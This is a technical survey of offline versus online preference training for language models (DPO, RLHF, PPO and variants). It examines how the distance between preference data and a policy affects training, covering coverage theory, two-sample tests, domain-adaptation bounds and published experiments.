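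Bland text from another model could score well for the same reason. If that model writes short, conventional sentences at a low temperature, the policy may assign each token a high probability, even though it would rarely write such uniform text itself.

The developer can avoid part of this problem by scoring fresh policy samples on the same prompts and treating unusually high scores, as well as unusually low ones, as a warning. Every other row in the table would then differ from the first. But this check would still miss some gaps. Suppose the policy answers "yes" and "no" equally often, and the dataset contains only "yes". The policy gives every response in both sets a probability of one half, so the scores are identical, although the total variation distance is 0.5.

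### Where two-sample tests do better, and where they do worse

A two-sample test can detect the missing "no" answers. A classifier that labels every "yes" as stored and every "no" as the policy's would be right 75% of the time, and MMD would be above zero with a kernel that distinguishes the two answers. Such tests can also detect text sampled at a low temperature, as Gao and colleagues found for MMD. If the dataset has only one response per prompt, however, the tests can detect its lack of variety only across prompts, for instance from a phrase that recurs in many responses.

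The policy's probabilities are more useful when sources are far from it, because average log-probabilities have no ceiling, unlike classifier accuracy. Under Gemma-2, the average consistency weight was 0.54 for Qwen2.5-72B's responses and 0.68 for Gemma-2's rewrites of them. Ranking sources by these probabilities is still not the same as ranking them by KL divergence, since the sources' entropies may differ.

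Log-probabilities also help find rare outliers that an overall test can miss. The developer can sort stored responses of similar length by log-probability and read the lowest-ranked ones.

The policy's probabilities can also reveal details that a kernel misses. If a stored answer gives 7 × 8 as 54 and the policy almost always writes 56, an embedding may place the two answers close together, but the policy gives the token "54" a very low probability. Averaging can hide such a token, because in a 200-token response, a single token with a probability of one in a million lowers the consistency weight by only about 7%. The developer should therefore look at the least probable tokens as well as the average.

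Using both approaches takes little more work than using one. The responses that the developer samples from the policy for a two-sample test can also serve as the baseline for the log-probabilities, and scoring each response takes one pass through the policy.

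## Which kind of distance could harm training?

Training on data far from a policy does not always harm the policy. Which distances matter depends on how off-policy data could do harm. Theorists have proposed several explanations, and these imply different quantities to measure.

### Responses that the data don't cover

Coverage is how well a dataset includes the responses a policy is likely to produce. DPO computes its loss only on stored responses, so the loss doesn't directly control the probability of any others. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong in an example with three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy produces only A and B, and it generated the dataset, so C never appears there.

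Suppose DPO learns rewards for A and B that are both 0.01 too low. The difference between the rewards is still correct, so the loss is as low as it can be. With $\beta = 0.1$, however, the error makes A and B each 9.5% less probable than under the best policy, and the missing 9.5% goes to C. Because the reference policy gives C zero probability, the trained policy's KL divergence from it is infinite. The RLHF objective subtracts a multiple of that divergence, so its value for this policy is minus infinity.

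To rule out such failures, DPO needs global coverage. There must be a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

"Every policy" includes one that always gives the same response, so the reference policy must give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ ten-token responses, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{47}$ even for responses this short. Song and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of its implied rewards on the data. This bound is too loose to be useful for a real language model because $C_{\text{glo}}$ is so large.

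RLHF needs only local coverage, which limits the same ratio for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. RLHF stays in that region because it samples from the current policy and penalises drift from the reference on those samples. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R/\beta$, or 20 nats for $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. The bound on RLHF's shortfall has the same form as DPO's, but it uses the local coverage constant, which is never larger than the global one.

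Even the local constant can be enormous. Suppose a policy writes some response 1% of the time, and the reference policy writes it $5\times10^{21}$ times less often. If the two policies otherwise agree, their KL divergence is only about half a nat. A small KL divergence doesn't ensure a reasonably small ratio, so Song and colleagues have to assume one. They prove that DPO can return a bad policy, but not that it usually does.

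They tested the explanation with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which keeps DPO's loss on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled responses from the current policy. Training on UltraFeedback raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 26.0% to 30.7% with HyPO and to 28.4% with DPO. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the final KL divergence was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO, and the win rates were 50.5% and 44.4%. Both methods started with the same distance between the preference data and the policy, so the harm a gap does depends partly on the training method.

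### Covering the best policy

The data and the reference policy often come from different sources, and Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, treat them separately. One of their experiments has a single prompt and three responses:

| Response | Average reward | Share of dataset | Probability under reference policy |
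|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 4% | 0.025% |
| B | 1.5 | 93% | 0.025% |
| C | 1.0 | 3% | 99.95% |

The total variation distance between the dataset and the reference policy is 0.97, so a classifier could tell them apart with 98.5% accuracy. Yet the dataset consists mostly of the best response. Barla and colleagues express this with the single-policy concentrability coefficient, which for one prompt is

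$$C^* = \sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y)^2}{\mu(y)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the dataset's distribution and $\pi^*$ is the policy that training should reach. For a policy that always answers B, the coefficient is $1/0.93 = 1.08$, close to its minimum of 1. The all-policy version uses the policy with the largest coefficient, which always answers C and gives $1/0.03 = 33$.

DPO's guarantee depends on the all-policy coefficient, and in this experiment DPO failed. The dataset contains so few examples of A and C that one of them can look better than B by chance. An earlier method, χ²PO, tries to prevent such errors by penalising responses that are rare under the reference policy. It failed too, because B, the best response, was rare under that policy. Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours responses that all of them rate highly. It found B reliably once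 the dataset was large enough.

They also ran the experiment with the dataset's distribution as the reference policy, which reduced the distance to zero. χ²PO now worked, but DPO still did worse than both other methods. DPO did badly at distances of 0 and 0.97 because A and C were equally rare in the data both times.

The coefficient $C^*$ is hard to use on real preference data because nobody knows the best policy before training, and for UltraFeedback the data distribution is also unknown. PEPO's guarantee doesn't require knowing that distribution, but it covers only problems with a finite set of possible responses, and the amount of data it requires grows with the square of the size of that set. The guarantee is a guide to what matters, but it can't be used to calculate how much data a language model needs.

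### Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly

A different concern is that the policy may start by preferring the response that the judge rejected. Let $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the reference policy's log-probability margin, chosen minus rejected. The best policy for the RLHF objective has the margin

$$\delta^* = \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a two-point difference in reward raises the margin by 20 nats. If the margin starts at −30, it ends at −10, so the policy still gives the rejected response about 22,000 times the probability of the chosen one. This is the best available compromise between increasing reward and limiting the KL penalty.

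Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) that DPO and RLHF have the same objective if and only if $\delta^*$ is positive for every pair. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta=0.1$, they found that $\delta^*$ was not positive for 45.5% of pairs. The reward difference raised the margin by only 0.20 on average, while the starting margins had a standard deviation of 46.69.

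That share doesn't measure an off-policy gap. Nearly half of the pairs failed even though the policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote both responses in each pair of the SimPO team's dataset. The share also depends on the scale of the rewards. An average increase of 0.20 implies an average reward difference of 0.02, at which a Bradley–Terry judge would prefer the chosen response only 50.5% of the time. That seems too weak a preference between the best and worst of five responses. If the typical difference were two points and the margins were roughly normal, about 30% of pairs would fail.

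The "if and only if" is also too strong. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that RLHF and DPO do equally well given unlimited data and models that can represent the true reward and the best policy. Their result doesn't require the reference policy to rank any pair correctly. To see why, suppose many judges label the pair with a two-point difference, and about 88% choose one response and 12% the other. DPO's average loss is lowest when the margin has risen by exactly 20 nats, as in RLHF, whether it started at −30 or +30.

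For pairs that fail their condition, Yang and colleagues compare RLHF with a DPO loss that counts only the recorded label. That loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it has no finite optimum, whether or not a pair meets the condition. The condition identifies pairs on which the ideal RLHF policy would still prefer the rejected response, but it doesn't identify where DPO and RLHF differ.

They also deliberately made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the pairs. The share of pairs failing the condition was then 52.9%, 56.8% and 60.0%. After DPO on the remaining pairs, the length-controlled win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. A variant of DPO that requires a larger margin scored 24% to 28%, which suggests that badly ranked pairs do limit DPO's performance. But DPO's win rate didn't fall steadily as the share rose, and each run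 also had fewer training pairs than the one before.

DPO and RLHF can also differ for reasons unrelated to the source of the data. Shi and colleagues analyze a setting in which the reference policy generates every pair. They find that RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the policy model is too limited to represent the best policy, and that DPO does at least as well as RLHF if the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward.

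### Where the lost probability goes

DPO can make both responses in a pair less probable, and the lost probability has to go somewhere. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, argue that much of it goes to responses outside the dataset. They start from how strongly the loss $\mathcal{L}$ reacts to a change in each response's probability:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi(y_l \mid x)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi(y_w \mid x)} = -\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}$$

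If the chosen response has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, the DPO loss is 100 times as sensitive to the rejected one's probability. On one account, DPO soon does little except suppress rejected responses. Chosen responses share many tokens with rejected ones, so they become less probable too, and unseen responses become more probable.

Yan and colleagues illustrated this with a small network that chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four of the responses appear in the data as chosen, four appear as rejected, and two never appear. They simulated on-policy responses with a starting probability of 0.12 and off-policy responses with 0.02. The problem was mildest when both the chosen and rejected responses started at 0.12. In that case, the best response peaked at a probability of about 0.6, and little probability spread to the unseen responses. However, the network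 trained on the same few pairs for up to 2,000 epochs, while DPO on a language model typically lasts one.

*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) derives the same ratio. In its simulation of 100 responses, DPO and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF, made similar updates when the policy supplied the data. When every response was equally likely to appear in the data, DPO made much larger changes to responses that the policy rarely writes. The paper differs from Yan and colleagues on the mechanism. Its analysis assumes that training on one response barely affects the scores of others, whereas their explanation depends on responses sharing tokens.

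The formula also makes the imbalance look larger than it is. In terms of log-probabilities, DPO pushes the chosen response up exactly as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down. The effect on other responses depends on which of the two was more probable beforehand.

Suppose the policy gives the chosen response's next token a probability of 2%, the rejected response's 50%, and all other tokens 48% combined. Training raises the chosen token's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) by 1 and lowers the rejected token's by 1. The chosen token rises to 7.6%, the rejected one falls to 25.6%, and the others rise to 66.8%. Most of the probability the rejected token lost has gone to tokens in neither response. If the chosen token had started at 50% and the rejected one at 2%, the same update would have reduced the others from 48% to 26%.

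In this example, probability shifts to unseen text when the policy initially assigns the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Swapping the labels reverses the effect but leaves the responses unchanged, so a two-sample test on the pooled responses can't distinguish the two cases.

### Two datasets that the tests rank the wrong way round

Coverage depends on the density ratio $\pi/\mu$, the policy's probability of a response divided by the dataset's. The ratio is large when the policy produces responses that the dataset lacks. Extra material in the dataset matters much less. Even if half the data is added text that the policy wouldn't produce, the ratio at most doubles. Total variation distance and MMD stay the same if the policy and the dataset are swapped, so their values don't show whether the dataset is missing responses or has extra ones.

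Half the responses in a dataset could come from the policy, while the other half is text the policy would never write. Another dataset could contain only responses the policy wrote, after a filter removed one kind that makes up 1% of the policy's output.

| | Half foreign text | 1% missing |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Best classifier accuracy | 75% | 50.5% |
| Largest possible MMD, for a kernel between 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.014 |
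| KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\Vert\,\pi)$ | infinite | 0.01 |
| KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\mu)$ | 0.69 | infinite |
| Largest value of $\pi/\mu$ | 2 | infinite |

A classifier test would easily detect the foreign text, but every response the policy might write is at least half as common in the dataset as in the policy's own output. A developer could therefore match the coverage of a purely on-policy dataset by collecting twice as many responses.

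The filtered dataset would probably pass the test. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 50.5% needs about 62,000 held-out responses for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level (one-sided). Someone who already knew what was missing could count how often it appears, and would need only about 670 responses from each source.

A gap of 1% between the preference data and the policy's output can matter because training magnifies it. Suppose the data lacks a kind of response that makes up 1% of the policy's output, and the reward model mistakenly scores those responses one point above everything else. With $\beta = 0.1$, the RLHF objective multiplies their probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, relative to the rest, so they grow from 1% of the output to 99.6%. If the reward model scores them one point too low instead, they practically disappear, which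 does little damage unless they were valuable.

A classifier can still provide some one-sided information if the developer uses its probabilities instead of its accuracy. With equal numbers from each source, a policy response given less than a 1-in-11 probability of coming from the dataset is, by the classifier's estimate, more than ten times as common under the policy as in the dataset. With an ideal classifier, the share of policy responses below that cutoff would be zero for the half-foreign dataset and 1% for the filtered one. For a dataset written entirely by other models, the share would probably be close to 100%, so it would saturate just as accuracy does.

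### When responses share features

Policies can improve when trained on data written by other models, as Zhou and colleagues' Mistral model did with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback. Yet almost any such dataset would seem unusable if the coverage ratio were taken literally. In the earlier example of two sources that differ in 20 habits, a typical policy response is about six billion times as probable under the policy as under the dataset.

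The likely explanation is that models generalise from one response to another. Song and colleagues analyse the case where a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the policy's log-probabilities depend on the same features. Suppose a response can be correct, concise, both or neither, and the reference policy writes each kind 25% of the time. The dataset contains equal numbers of the other three kinds but no responses that are both correct and concise. If each feature is worth one point and $\beta = 1$, ideal DPO training has this effect:

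| Response | In the dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | yes | 25% | 7% |
| Correct only | yes | 25% | 20% |
| Concise only | yes | 25% | 20% |
| Correct and concise | no | 25% | 53% |

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can make every kind of response in the dataset less probable and the best kind, which the dataset lacks, more probable. So a fall in the probability of chosen responses isn't by itself a sign of harm. But if the model generalises badly, the same shift could favour poor responses.

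In this setting, a different measure of coverage replaces the density ratio:

$$\phi(y)^\top \Sigma_\mu^{-1} \phi(y), \qquad \Sigma_\mu = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\phi(y)\phi(y)^\top\big]$$

Here $\phi(y)$ lists the response's features, and a policy's coverage is the average of this quantity over its responses. For the unseen kind of response the value is 6, although its density ratio is infinite. The value is small when the dataset varies enough in every feature the policy uses. MMD with a linear kernel on the same features would compare only the features' averages, so it could be small for a dataset that hardly varies. For a real language model, nobody knows which features to put in $\phi$.

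### A bound that does use distance

Domain adaptation, the study of classifiers trained on one distribution and used on another, offers a better case for two-sample measures. A reward model fits the description, since it learns to predict a judge's choices on the dataset's pairs and must then predict them on the policy's pairs. In lecture slides on this problem, Tian (2024) gives a bound that holds with high probability:

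$$R_\pi(\hat h) \le \min_h R_\pi(h) + 2C\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}} + 2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu|f_\mu - f_\pi| + 2\,\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\pi)$$

The left side is the trained model's error rate on the policy's pairs. The first term on the right is the lowest error any model of the same type could achieve on those pairs. The second is the error added by learning from only $n$ pairs, which grows with the model's flexibility $V$ ($C$ is a constant). The third is the change in the labelling rule $f$ from one source to the other, which is zero if the same judge applies the same standards to both. The last is the total variation distance between the two sources of pairs.

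For the dataset with 1% of responses missing, about 2% of the policy's pairs contain a missing response, so the distance term adds at most 4 percentage points to the error. For the half-foreign dataset, it adds at least 100 points, which makes the bound useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. The bound is also useless for most datasets from other model families.

A sharper and widely used version replaces total variation with a distance that a restricted classifier can estimate:

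$$R_\pi(h) \le R_\mu(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(\mu,\pi) + \lambda$$

Two reward models of the chosen type may disagree at different rates on the dataset's pairs and on the policy's pairs. The largest difference between these rates, over all choices of the two models, is $d/2$. It equals $2a-1$, where $a$ is the best accuracy of a classifier that separates the sources using only these patterns of disagreement. An accuracy of 55% would therefore add 10 percentage points to the error bound. Restricting the classifier is an advantage here because a difference in punctuation that no reward model of this type could use would add nothing to the bound.

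The remaining term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that a single model can achieve on both sources. It is large if, say, judges reward length in the dataset's responses but penalise it in the policy's, and the model can't distinguish the two sources. Estimating $\lambda$ requires judgements on pairs of the policy's responses, which a two-sample test doesn't use.

Both bounds limit how often, under one fixed policy, a model picks the wrong response from a pair. But RLHF changes the policy, steering it towards responses that the reward model overrates. In the filtered dataset, a kind of response that started at 1% could contribute little to the error rate and still come to dominate the policy's output. DPO has a similar weakness. In the example with A, B and C, the trained policy ranks A and B perfectly but still writes C 9.5% of the time.

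## When has data closer to the policy worked better?

In several experiments, preference data closer to the policy produced better models. The researchers judged closeness by the source of the responses, or by which data the starting model had already learned from, not with a two-sample test. In most of the experiments something else changed too, such as the judge, the quality of the responses or the skill of the starting model.

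### Fresh responses against stored ones

In May 2024 Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared online and offline training, using the same loss for both. They used T5X models, which follow a design from 2020, and most of their policies had 770 million parameters. The four tasks were summarisation, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and conversations from Chatbot Arena.

For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the original labels, then relabelled every stored pair with it and treated the new labels as the truth. In offline training, they trained the policy directly on the relabelled pairs. In online training, they trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on those pairs and used it to label new pairs generated by the current policy. The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that pulls the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed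 target instead of rewarding ever larger differences.

The golden judge then compared each trained policy with a strong baseline on 2,048 prompts. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its win rate rose and later fell. At the same KL divergence from the starting point, online policies generally did better. The best online policy also beat the best offline one on all four tasks, even though Tang and colleagues had tried many hyperparameter settings for offline training and only one for online training.

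A large initial gap between the data and the policy probably doesn't explain this result. The researchers had fine-tuned the starting policy on both responses of every pair, for three or four passes, and they treat the two responses as approximately sampled from that policy. A two-sample test before preference training would probably have found these data much closer to the policy than UltraFeedback is to a typical Llama model.

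Their next experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of distance. They saved every labeled pair from the online run and trained a new policy on those pairs offline. Training on the pairs in the order they were generated reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected. Training on them in random order worked little better than training on the original stored data on most tasks. Mild shuffling did no harm, but shuffling beyond a certain point reduced performance markedly.

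A two-sample test on the whole dataset would give the same result for both orders. Shuffling changes how far each batch is from the policy when the policy trains on it. In the original order, the policy always trains on its own latest responses. After shuffling, it may train on responses from the end of the online run when it has barely changed, or on responses from the beginning when it is well trained. The prompts, responses, labels and loss stay the same, so this is good evidence that stale data can hurt.

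Shuffling also moves some of the weak early responses to the end of training, which could have hurt performance. To test whether better responses would help, Tang and colleagues used the final online policy, after 4,000 steps, to generate both responses to every prompt, and the golden judge to label them. A policy trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting point and remained far worse than the policy that generated them. In theory, training should produce a policy better than the one that generated the data. Tang and colleagues suspect the theory fails here because it assumes full coverage.

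They also paired responses from different stages of the online run. Pairing a response from the starting policy with one from the 800-step policy worked better than pairing responses from the 800-step and 4,000-step policies. The original stored pairs, in which both responses were close to the starting policy, were also hard to beat. Taking at least one response from the starting policy seemed to matter most. The golden judge labelled all these datasets, so a change of judge can't explain the differences. Response quality can't easily explain them either, because the datasets that worked better contained weaker responses. The starting policy probably lost most comparisons with the 800-step policy, so the on-policy responses were probably mainly the rejected ones. That would fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that closeness to the policy matters more for the rejected response than for the chosen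 one.

However, the shuffled data worked nearly as well as online training on the Chatbot Arena task, and also with a simpler loss that only makes the better response of each pair more probable. As the policies grew to 11 billion parameters, the disadvantage of shuffled data shrank on two of the three tasks tested. The disadvantage of stale data therefore depends on the task, the loss and the size of the model, and the results for 770-million-parameter policies may overstate it for current ones.

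### Ranking pairs well is a different skill

In experiments by Tang and colleagues, how well a trained policy ranked the stored pairs was a poor guide to the quality of its responses. A policy ranks a pair correctly if training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by more than that of the rejected one. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs correctly and online policies slightly below 50%, but the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline runs alone, ranking accuracy correlated little with win rate.

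They also tested the rankings on pairs that the online run had generated. The separate preference model was more accurate than either kind of policy, but its accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the stored data, which is the problem the domain adaptation bounds address. Online training still produced better policies, even as the preference model became less accurate.

### Moving the model towards the data

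A developer can move the model closer to the data before preference training instead of replacing the data. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Safe-RLHF, a dataset of questions with labels for helpfulness and safety, and a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama model on APPS, a set of programming problems.

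| Task and starting model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF, general fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 99.5% |
| Safe-RLHF, further fine-tuned on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | 99.6% |
| APPS, pretrained model | 0.24% | 13.8% |
| APPS, after supervised fine-tuning | 12.8% | 15.1% |

The Safe-RLHF figures are the share of safe responses, and the APPS figures are the share of problems solved within five attempts. Moving the model closer to the data helped DPO far more than PPO, which generates its own responses during training. Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO is more sensitive to the mismatch between the model and the data.

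But fine-tuning also teaches the model the task. Before any preference training, the fine-tuned model solved about 12.7% of the APPS problems, based on the results Xu and colleagues report for three difficulty levels, weighted by the number of problems at each level. DPO left its performance almost unchanged. By the same calculation, the pretrained model solved about 8.5% when given a few examples first, and it lost nearly all of that ability after DPO. On this task, the closer starting point prevented a collapse but didn't produce a gain.

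Part of the closer model's lead on Safe-RLHF also existed before DPO. The model with general fine-tuning gave safe responses 41.6% of the time before DPO. Xu and colleagues also list a fine-tuned Llama 2 model at 52.1%, which seems to be the one they tuned on safe responses. If so, DPO added 13.8 points to the more distant model and 19.7 to the closer one. The closer model finished about 16 points ahead, but it gained only about 6 points more from DPO.

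The choice of pairs had a larger effect than the choice of starting model. When Xu and colleagues dropped pairs in which both responses were unsafe, the safety rate rose from 71.8% to 80.8%. Dropping pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the model much less helpful. These filters may have slightly changed the distance between the data and the policy, but their main purpose was to remove pairs that gave no clear signal about safety.

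Xu and colleagues also replaced the stored responses with the model's own and had a reward model label them. One round of DPO on these fresh pairs brought the safety rate to 86.7%, and three rounds brought it to 99.9%. The trained model's responses were less helpful than after DPO on the stored pairs. Because the reward model's labels also replaced the dataset's, the experiment doesn't show how much of the safety gain came from the fresh responses.

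Programs can be judged more cleanly, because test cases show whether they work. On APPS, Xu and colleagues had the model write five programs per problem and used the tests to label them. If all five failed, they used a stored solution as the chosen response. DPO on these mostly on-policy pairs didn't improve on supervised fine-tuning at any of three model sizes. The 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems before DPO, 34.2% after it, and 44.4% after PPO instead. On CodeContest, a harder set, the fine-tuned model solved 15.2% of the problems. DPO reduced this to zero with stored programs and to 3.2% with fresh ones, so the closer data did less harm but still left the model worse than it was before DPO.

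Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, tried a similar approach with a newer model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which answers questions about images. Their preference data had been gathered for a different model family, InternVL. They compared running DPO directly on the original model with fine-tuning it on the chosen responses before DPO, the remedy that Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023. With fine-tuning first, training was steadier, and the model reached a lower final loss and ranked the pairs more accurately.

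They don't report how well the resulting model answered questions. Tang and colleagues found little connection between ranking accuracy and response quality, so the result shows that fine-tuning made the pairs easier to fit but doesn't show that it improved the model.

### Where the best responses lie

Fresh responses don't always help. Tajwar and colleagues tested whether the value of fresh responses depends on how likely the policy already is to write good ones. They began with a toy problem with responses of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The best responses were rare under the starting policy with one reward function and common with another. Training on older samples slowed learning in both cases, but much less when the best responses were common.

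Tajwar and colleagues then tested language models, basing the reward on response length so they always knew its true value. In one task the shortest response was best, and in another the best response had the dataset's average length. For each task, they trained a reward model on preference pairs and used PPO to train the policy against it. They compared training on fresh responses with training on responses up to three updates old.

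| Best response | Under the starting policy | Preference data | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | Common | Close to the policy | Almost none |
| Shortest | Rare | Close to the policy | Faster learning and shorter responses |
| Shortest | Rare | Far from the policy: 95% cut short | A larger benefit |

The first two rows had similar data and the same degrees of staleness, but only one showed a benefit. A two-sample test can't predict this difference because it doesn't use the judge's preferences. If the policy already writes good responses often, training only has to make them more frequent. If it rarely writes them, training has to change it a lot, and each new batch gives the reward model responses that the policy could not have produced earlier.

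In the experiment in the third row, Tajwar and colleagues cut short most of the responses in the preference data. Closer data helped more there, which suggests that distance between the data and the policy matters. But they didn't test distant data in a task where the best responses were common. That test would show whether a large distance does harm when the policy has little to learn.

The training algorithm also mattered. PPO could take eight gradient steps on each batch of responses without losing performance, probably because it limits the influence of responses whose probability has changed too much. When the policy instead imitated the best of several samples, two steps worked better than one, but taking many more reduced performance. All these samples came from recent versions of the same policy, so we can't tell from these results how much harm responses from an unrelated model would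 do.

### Does sampling add anything?

A more basic objection, which *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* presents in detail, is that fresh responses contain no new information about what people want. In online training, a reward model usually labels these responses, and it was trained on the same stored pairs that offline DPO uses. All its information about people's preferences comes from those pairs or from the model it was initialized from. The policy's responses can't add any, because no person has judged them.

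*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also proves that both routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, including perfect optimisation and a reward model that can represent exactly the same preferences as the policy. In the paper's experiments, the two routes gave different results. These experiments trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss throughout. For the fresh data, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed the pair. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summary to one written by a person.

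| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on stored pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on fresh pairs from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on stored pairs, then on fresh pairs from the result | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Extra training doesn't explain the advantage. DPO took the same number of steps on stored pairs as on fresh pairs from the fine-tuned model, and a second pass over the stored pairs brought the smaller model only to 52.2%. But the fresh pairs also differed from the stored ones in other ways. A reward model had labelled them, and each pair contained the best and worst of 25 responses, so the contrast between the two was probably larger.

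The paper's explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can therefore learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and online training then searches only among policies that are best according to simple rules. DPO has to search among all policies, most of which correspond to no simple rule, so it needs more data to find a good one. In support, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters picked the best of several summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as a reward model of the policy's size did.

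If this is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. The paper reports tests of two such cases with the smaller model. In the first, summaries had only two words. DPO on stored pairs reached 21.9%, and a further round on fresh pairs raised this to 23.2%. In the second, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a hidden reference summary. DPO scored 0.354, and 0.352 after training on fresh pairs.

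Both results fit the explanation, but they could also have occurred because distance mattered less in these experiments. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so two models are much more likely to produce the same one, and stored pairs cover more of the policy's possible outputs. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the stored pairs came from the policy, so the starting gap was small. The reward model also had no access to the reference summaries, which would have made its labels on fresh responses unreliable.

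In another experiment, on the full summarisation task, the fine-tuned starting model wrote all the stored responses, so there was no initial gap between the data and the policy. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and DPO on these pairs scored 56.8%. The score was 58.8% when the reward model labelled fresh responses from the same starting model, and 65.2% when it labelled responses from the model that DPO had produced. Updating the source of the responses helped even though the original data were on-policy in the looser sense. But it also added a second round of training, and this time the paper reports no second pass over the stored pairs for comparison.

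The information argument applies to responses from any model, not only the policy's. Testing whether closeness matters would require the same reward model to label responses from the policy and from an unrelated model, with the same selection rule and number of pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* doesn't report that comparison. In the shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues, the same preference model labelled the pairs used in both orders, so a simpler judge can't explain why the original order worked better.

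### How much comes from the preference model?

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, improved the labels without changing the responses. They used Anthropic's dialogue data, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, and a reward model based on Mistral 7B as the ground-truth judge. They also ran three rounds of iterative DPO, which trains a separate preference model on the stored pairs and uses it to label new responses from the current policy.

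Their own method, DP3O, trains the same kind of preference model but applies it to the stored pairs. Ordinary DPO treats every recorded choice as certain. DP3O mixes in the preference model's probability, so a pair with a probability near 50% has less influence than a clear one. They also flipped some labels at random to test each method with a less accurate judge. The table gives the average win rate against the starting model's responses and the dataset's chosen ones.

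| Method | Responses | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Stored | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | Stored | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO | Fresh | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, iterative DPO beat DPO by 9.4 points. DP3O achieved 4.7 of those points with the stored responses, so its gain can't come from data closer to the policy. DP3O worked less well when the probabilities came from the DPO-trained policy instead of a separate preference model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the preference model accounts for a substantial part of the online advantage, though they accept that fresh responses probably contribute too.

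Iterative DPO treats the preference model's choices as certain, so DP3O's gain from using probabilities isn't necessarily part of iterative DPO's advantage. Iterative DPO also picks the best and worst of several responses, which DP3O can't do with stored pairs. These differences make it too simple to credit half of the advantage to the preference model and half to closeness.

The preference model seems to help because it has less freedom to fit mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues trained both models on randomly flipped labels, the DPO model could memorise the labels completely, while the separate preference model did no better than guessing. The preference model also chose the best and worst of up to 16 new responses more accurately than the policy did.

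With 45% of the labels flipped, the preference model learned little, and iterative DPO fell from first place to last. The training data still came from the policy itself, but the inaccurate preference model determined which responses were reinforced, and its errors accumulated over three rounds.

Yu and colleagues found something similar without adding noise. Their image model wrote 32 responses to each question, and they compared two ways of choosing pairs from them. Filtering the responses by outcome alone lowered the model's average score on three benchmarks from 81.1 to 75.8. Scoring each response against a checklist written for that question raised the average to 82.7. The policy wrote all the responses in both cases, so the nearly seven-point difference came from the choice of pairs.

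## When has more distant data worked as well or better?

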